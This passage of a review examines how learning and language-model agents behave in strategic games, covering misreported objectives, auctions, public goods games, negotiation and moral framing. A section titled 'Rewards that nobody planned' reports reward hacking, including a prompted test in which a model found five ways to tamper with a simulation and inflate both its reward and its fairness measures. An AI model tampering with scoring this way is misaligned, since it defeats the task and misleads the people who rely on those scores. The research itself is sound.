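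In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a user gains nothing by lying to their own agent if the other user is honest. Column's honest agent defects whatever Row's agent does, so Row gets 0 by committing to cooperate and 1 by committing to defect. An honest report also earns Row 1, so no other report can do better. Honesty by both users is therefore an equilibrium, in which each gets 1.

### Choosing an objective is a Prisoner's Dilemma

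Now suppose that each user picks one of two instructions, "maximise my payoff" or "maximise total welfare", and that each agent learns the one-shot game. An agent with the first instruction defects, and an agent with the second cooperates. If the users care only about their own payoffs, their choice looks like this:

| Users' true payoffs | Column's user picks total welfare | Column's user picks own payoff |
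|---|---|---|
| Row's user picks total welfare | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row's user picks own payoff | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The users' choice of instructions is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the original. Both agents follow their instructions perfectly, but each user still gains a point by picking the selfish instruction. A user who really cares about total welfare should pick the total-welfare instruction whatever the other user does, since it raises the total by 2.

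A third instruction changes the users' choice. "Make the lower payoff as large as possible" produces an agent that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. If both users choose it and their agents settle on 3, 3, a user who switches to "maximise my payoff" drops to 1, and one who switches to "maximise total welfare" stays at 3. (The agents could also settle on 1, 1, as noted earlier.)

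That protection depends on limiting users to a short menu of reports. If users can report any payoffs, Row's user can claim, for example, that cooperating against a defector is worth 100. Against Column's "lower payoff" agent, Row's agent then cooperates a quarter of the time, while Column's cooperates 99% of the time. Row's user gets about 3.7, and Column's user gets about 0.75, which is less than Column's user would get from mutual defection.

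The language-model agents that Piche and colleagues trained on Trust-and-Split suggest a similar choice in a repeated game. Their averages can be rearranged to show what a user would earn by choosing each kind of training:

| User's payoff per round | Partner is greedy | Partner trained on the sum | Partner uses Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Trained on the sum | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
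| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

With only the first two kinds of training available, users face a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a user gains very little by being greedy towards a cooperator. Adding Advantage Alignment creates a second equilibrium in which both users choose it and earn 41.6. If both users are greedy, neither has a reason to switch alone, so that equilibrium remains.

Users make different choices in other papers. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024), each player picks an entire learning algorithm, and in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), each picks the language model that will play for them.

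### When both users misreport and both lose

In Cournot competition, two firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
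| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (equilibrium) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If only one firm understates its costs to its agent, the agent overproduces, which pushes the rival's agent to cut back and raises the firm's profit from 1/36 to 1/32. If both firms do it, neither benefits from the other cutting back, and each firm's profit is 28% lower than if both were honest. Their customers gain from the lower price. If one firm's true costs are low enough compared with its rival's, it can understate them so far that the rival stops producing, and the firm then earns more than if both were honest.

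In games like matching pennies, the effects of the two users' misreports cancel out. In one variant, honest users get 1/5 and 1/3. If only the first user misreports, they can raise their payoff to 1/3, but if both misreport as well as they can, the payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3.

Economists had already studied the same problem in firms, under the name strategic delegation. Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner can gain by telling a manager to pursue something other than profit. In the standard results, owners who compete on quantity all do this and earn less than if none did, whereas owners who compete on price earn more. A manager's contract can only influence a rival who knows about it or can infer it. In the meta-game, users don't have to announce what they told their agents, because the rival's agent learns from the moves.

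### How far does the result reach?

Kolumbus and Nisan's predictions depend on the agents reaching a known equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever a game has more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, the play of some regret-minimising agents never converges, even on average. Chicken and the Stag Hunt both have more than one, so a user couldn't predict the effect of a misreport in either game without knowing more about the agents' algorithms.

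Minimising regret also doesn't stop an agent with three or more actions from repeatedly playing a bad one. Regret compares the agent's record only with single fixed actions, so the agent can play a bad action without regret if it does well enough with the others. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that regret-minimising sellers can sustain prices far above the competitive level, even in a market where repeatedly removing dominated prices leaves only prices close to that level. This conflicts with a lemma in the 2021 paper, which claims that regret-minimising agents always reach the equilibrium when this removal leaves a single outcome. The two-by-two examples and the theorem for players with a dominant strategy are unaffected, because the problem can't arise there.

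Nisan and Zerah also identify a large class of learners that do stop playing dominated actions. Q-learners that count future payoffs are not in this class, because they can accept a loss now for a later gain. Two such agents might cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even if each user tells their agent to maximize that user's own payoff. In that case, the users' choice of objective would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

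The reports in the meta-game stay fixed, whereas a real user could change them during play. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows why this matters with an example in which an opponent plays one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. Against a common type of regret-minimising agent, the opponent earns about 1 per round, while the best fixed commitment would earn it 0. Swap regret is a stricter measure that also compares each action an agent played with what every alternative would have earned in the same rounds. Agents that minimise swap regret can't be exploited this way.

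Finally, the user has to know what the other agent is like. In the first example, suppose that Column is a program that always plays left. An agent given Row's true payoffs would earn 2, while an agent whose user reported 5 for top-left would always play top and earn 1.

It is less clear whether people do misreport in this way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, but also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

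### Changing the rules for users

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let users tell their agents to pay other agents for particular actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, Row's user could offer Column slightly more than 1 for cooperating. Column's agent would then cooperate while Row's defected, giving Row just under 3 and Column just over 1. Both users would do better than the 1 each would get if both agents defected. If both users make the offer, both agents cooperate, the payments cancel out and each user gets 3. A user who then withdrew the offer would fall to about 1.

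Payments can harm people outside the game. Kolumbus and colleagues show that bidders' agents in an auction can use payments to collude and leave the seller with almost no revenue.

Users can also gain by lying to agents that bid for them in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated repeated auctions between two agents. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 always loses by reporting the truth. By reporting 1, the same user always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, because the rival's agent loses with any bid below 0.5 and so has no reason to keep its bids near that value.

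Kolumbus and Nisan found that in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, users do best by telling their agents the truth, at least with a common class of learners. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes randomised auctions in which misreporting gains almost nothing in the long run.

Sometimes users can't state their full preferences. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) studies advertisers who can give their bidding agents only a budget and a maximum bid. When the advertisers' choices form an equilibrium without randomisation, total welfare, measured by what advertisers would be willing to pay, is at least half of the best possible. If they can set only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

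## Do results from matrix games carry over to larger settings?

In a two-by-two game, two players each move once, and both can see the whole payoff table. Other tasks may take hundreds of moves and involve dozens of parties who don't know what the others want. They can also contain ways to earn reward that the designer never thought of, which can't happen in a matrix game because the designer has written down every outcome.

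### A negotiation with private values

DealOrNoDeal, the negotiation task that Kwon and colleagues used in 2023, is a longer game. A learning agent called Alice negotiated with a fixed program called Bob over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, a negotiation could last 100 steps, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The user wanted Alice to negotiate in one of four styles: versatile (never repeating a proposal), stubborn (making the same proposal repeatedly), competitive (getting more points than Bob), or push-over (getting fewer points than Bob). GPT-3 read three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation, and then judged Alice's negotiations during training.

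| Task | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy | Agent accuracy with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

GPT-3's labels look better in the negotiation, but the task there was easier. It had examples and only had to answer yes or no about one negotiation at a time, whereas its answer for a matrix game got no credit if a single cell was wrong.

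More importantly, the last column shows that agents with the true reward never failed in the matrix games but missed the requested style 16% of the time in the negotiation. Competitive agents trained on the true reward, for example, ended more negotiations without a deal, which left both sides with nothing and counted as a failure. Any failure in the matrix games therefore pointed to the labels, but in a longer game the user can't tell from a bad result whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

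Alice clearly learned the different negotiating styles. Trained on GPT-3's labels, the competitive Alice averaged 2.9 points more than Bob, and the push-over about 3 points fewer. The stubborn Alice failed to reach a deal in 18% of negotiations, even though Bob never learned. Two stubborn negotiators would repeat their proposals until time ran out, much like two drivers in Chicken who both go straight.

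Kwon and colleagues then asked ten people to choose a negotiating style without telling them how the researchers had defined the styles. People could also invent their own, and some asked for a polite or an ambitious negotiator. Each person picked three example negotiations and explained whether Alice had shown the chosen style. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the verdicts reversed. The participants then rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, and the first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

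An agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat. An agent that simply tried to win points would have been a fairer comparison, since it might have scored well with the four people who wanted a stubborn, competitive or ambitious negotiator.

The experiment had private values, but it didn't test the objectives for which they matter most. Suppose a hat is worth 6 to Alice, and she wants the total value to her and Bob to be as large as possible. She should keep the hat if Bob values it at less than 6 and give it to him if he values it at more. Only Bob knows his value, and if he wants the hat, he gains by saying 10. In a matrix game, Alice could read his value from the payoffs. The Trust-and-Split game of Piche and colleagues comes closer to testing these objectives because the players' hands are hidden. In that game, honest messages didn't stop the agents from demanding everything.

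### More than two players

When two people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can answer a defection by defecting, and only the defector suffers, but in a larger group the same response also hurts players who cooperated.

The usual game for studying this is the public goods game, which is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma for any number of players. Each player chooses how many of their tokens to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and shares it out equally. With four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything and 20 if no one gives anything, but a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything gets 44.

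The other three could retaliate by giving nothing in the next round, but then they would also hurt each other. Experimenters therefore often let players pay to fine a particular person. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people with language-model agents in a four-player game over ten rounds. The option to fine raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Unlike people, the agents mostly didn't respond to fines. Being fined in one round had almost no bearing on how much an agent fined others in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12).

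Coordination also gets harder in larger groups. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt, when a lone hunter gets 0, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts with a probability above 1/2. If the hunt needed three partners, each deciding independently, each would have to hunt with a probability above 0.79, because the hunt would succeed only if all three joined.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that language-model agents in a four-player Stag Hunt never cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When they could send each other a single word, cooperation rose to 48.3%. The word wasn't binding, so it could only have helped by changing what the agents expected of one another.

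A larger group can make things easier for a designer who sets everyone's rewards, though, because the share of the total that each player needs can shrink as the group grows, as in Apt and Schäfer's example.

### Ten agents and a thousand steps

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses two grid games, each with ten agents and 1,000 steps. One is Gathering, the apple game in which agents can fire a beam at each other. The other is a public goods game that unfolds over time, called Cleanup. In Cleanup, the agents share an orchard and a river that fills with waste, and apples grow back only while the river is fairly clean. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it fires the cleaning beam. An agent that cleans therefore loses reward immediately, while the apples come later and any agent can pick them.

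A simple Q-learner did badly in both games, even with hand-made features and extra rewards for cooperating. In Gathering, the agents' combined reward was 0.77 per step, compared with 1.29 for a program that just walks to the nearest apple. In Cleanup, it was −0.16. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in that game the payoff for each action comes in the same round. In Cleanup, the learner has to connect an immediate loss with apples that appear later, possibly in front of another agent.

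In Gallego's main method, a language model wrote a program that all ten agents ran, then revised it three times based on the results. The agents themselves did not learn by trial and error. In one condition, the model's feedback included only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included four social measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents are still collecting reward) and peace (how many agents are not knocked out). In both conditions, the model was told to maximise the reward per agent.

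| Game and model | Combined reward per step, score only | With social measures | Equality, score only | With social measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

An equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised Gemini's reward by 54% and made the outcome more equal, although the instruction never mentioned equality. But each condition had only three independent runs, and the results overlap. Gemini's results ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the score alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra measures.

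Gallego's explanation is that a low score in Cleanup can result from too few cleaners or too many. With too few, pollution stops the apples from growing, and with too many, the reward lost to cleaning cancels the gains. Both can produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't indicate whether to add or remove cleaners. The other measures distinguish the two cases, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Consistent with this explanation, the models wrote programs that sent out more cleaners as pollution rose when they were given the measures, and programs that assigned a fixed number when they were not. Gathering has no such ambiguity, which would explain why the measures made little difference there.

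The yes-or-no reward for Rawlsian fairness in Chicken has the same flaw, since it scores an outcome where only one player swerves no higher than a crash. In this case, a lesson from a two-by-two game seems to hold in a much larger one.

These results provide little evidence about stability, however. All ten agents run the same program and can see the entire grid, so the language model comes close to controlling them jointly. Nobody tested what happens when one agent runs a different program that picks apples but never cleans. Gallego lists giving agents different programs as a next step.

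### Rewards that nobody planned

*The End of Reward Engineering* gives an invented example of warehouse robots that earn points for picking up a screw and learn to pick up and drop the same one repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking. A real example comes from the experiments of Lee and colleagues, where a robot threw its package at the target.

Gallego found no evidence of reward hacking in the main experiments, but also ran a separate test in which the prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for weaknesses. The model found five ways for a program to tamper with the simulation, and these multiplied the reward by up to 59. The social measures of efficiency, equality and sustainability also improved. All three are calculated from the rewards that the simulation records, so a program that corrupts the simulation can make them look good. The measures that helped the models improve their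 programs would therefore not have protected against cheating.

It is not yet known whether models would find such exploits without a prompt to look for them. Matrix games can't help answer this, because an agent that only picks one of four listed outcomes can't tamper with the scoring. Perfect behaviour in a matrix game is therefore no evidence that an agent will leave the scoring alone when it can change it.

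### The same payoffs in a different story

GPT-3 labelled outcomes less accurately when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, kept the payoffs and changed the story around them. In one story, two companies sell a household cleaner and each decides whether to make it with a safe formula or a cheaper, harmful one. In another, two AI companies decide whether to train on private data. In the third, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In a month with 88 customers, the first two stories give these profits, and the third gives the same numbers when each partner has earned 44:

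| 88 customers | Kate chooses safe | Kate chooses harmful |
|---|---|---|
| John chooses safe | 44, 44 | 22, 66 |
| John chooses harmful | 66, 22 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Backmann and colleagues also wrote a two-player public goods game for each story, and versions of both games with no moral content. They had nine language models play against a partner that always cooperated or always defected, so defecting earned the agent more in every round. In half of the set-ups, the game ended early if the agent's income fell too low. The table gives the average rate of cooperation for six of the models, counting a partial contribution to the public good as partial cooperation.

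| Model | No moral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral story, though by very different amounts. Rewording some of the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 while keeping the story the same changed the scores by only about 2 percentage points on average, so the models seem to have responded to the story's content rather than the exact wording.

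The extra cooperation is not a sign that the models cared more about total welfare. When only one company uses the harmful formula, the profits add up to 88, the same as when neither does. In the public goods stories, the contributions were returned in equal shares without being multiplied, so the players' combined income was the same whatever they paid in. The cooperative choice protected a contract, the environment or somebody's privacy. The payoff table assigns no value to any of these, so a reward calculated from it would miss the main reason to cooperate.

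Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. This is a little odd because breaking the contract harms only the partner, while the other two stories have victims who aren't playing. Backmann and colleagues suggest that it mattered whether the players were partners or competitors.

The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal, so the experiment measured how models behave by default, not whether they follow instructions. Defaults also differ between models. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), GPT-5 mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o mini, which was the most cooperative model in Backmann and colleagues' stories.

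### From number games to other tasks

If a story can change how a model plays, values that a model learns from bare numbers may not carry over to other settings. Tennant and colleagues trained a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma and tested it on other matrix games. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) argue that good results there are weak evidence of generalisation, because the test games were very similar to the training game and the training was long. They also say that Tennant and colleagues' study and the one by Lu and colleagues trained models on answers and ignored the reasoning, but the training examples in the 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' study do spell out the reasoning.

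The complaint about similarity is a good one, because Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model kept cooperating even in the test game where cooperation lowered the total payoff.

An and Du trained on written dilemmas instead. They took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to match the decisions and reasoning of one of these frameworks. On dilemmas not used in training, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

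These figures are hard to interpret. The score is a share that compares how well the model's choices fit one framework with how well they fit the other two, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the formula magnifies the differences. At a temperature of 1, the score could not move by more than 0.42, so the researchers must have used a lower temperature, which makes small differences look larger. Their own objection also applies to their test to some extent, because the test and training dilemmas came from the same collection, had the same two-option format, and were labelled by the same model.

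*Pedagogical Games*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a more demanding test. A language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, was then placed in interactive environments unrelated to the games. It took up to 35% fewer harmful actions, but only after training on repeated public goods games. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity, the family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, didn't have this effect. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability.

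This answers An and Du's objection better than their own experiment does, because the test no longer resembles the training. It also partly proves them right, since training on the kind of game that Tennant and colleagues used didn't transfer. One possible reason is that a reciprocity game teaches a model to retaliate as well as to cooperate, whereas a public goods game mostly teaches it to give something up for others.

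The 35% figure is the largest reduction, not the average. A drop in harmful actions is also limited evidence, because a model that had become more cautious in general would cause less harm too. It would help to know whether the model still completed its tasks, and whether a model trained for total welfare behaved differently in the new environments from one trained for equality, for example. If they behaved the same, the training may have made the model less harmful without giving it any particular objective.

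More practice on games does not always help. Madmoun and Lahlou took agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the results depend heavily on how the series is designed. That fits the finding in *Pedagogical Games* that the difficulty has to suit the model, though developers can't tell from either result which games to choose in advance.

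### Will anyone still write rewards by hand?

*The End of Reward Engineering* predicts that language models will make hand-written rewards for groups of agents obsolete. At first, engineers would correct rewards that a model had drafted. Later, agents would negotiate in ordinary language, and eventually they might coordinate without needing to communicate.

The evidence behind this forecast comes mostly from agents that learn alone. Eureka's rewards, for instance, beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. The paper admits that there are few direct demonstrations with several agents, and it proposes five experiments to fill the gap:

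- Compare a language model's rewards with those of experts and of automated methods, in tasks such as traffic and the sharing of scarce resources.
- Use one written instruction for groups of two, five and ten agents, and then in unrelated settings such as warehouses and sensor networks.
- Change the conditions during training, for example by adding two agents to a team of four or by announcing that safety now matters more than speed, and measure how quickly the team recovers.
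- Increase the number of agents from 2 to 50 and record how much extra design work each method needs.
- Ask 60 people to predict and correct the agents' behaviour, working either from the reward code or from a two-sentence description.

The paper reports no results for any of these. Gallego's study has ten agents, but the language model wrote their behaviour, not their rewards. The first four experiments would each take an estimated 500 to 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip, which a well-funded laboratory can afford.

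The first experiment would be the most informative, because sharing scarce resources can put the agents' interests in conflict. A clearly written objective doesn't remove that conflict, and the rewards still have to make the intended outcome stable.

The last experiment could be misleading if the agents' interests never conflict. Someone who reads that two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma should "maximise total welfare" will probably predict that both cooperate, but they would have to check the code to know whether both agents train on the total.
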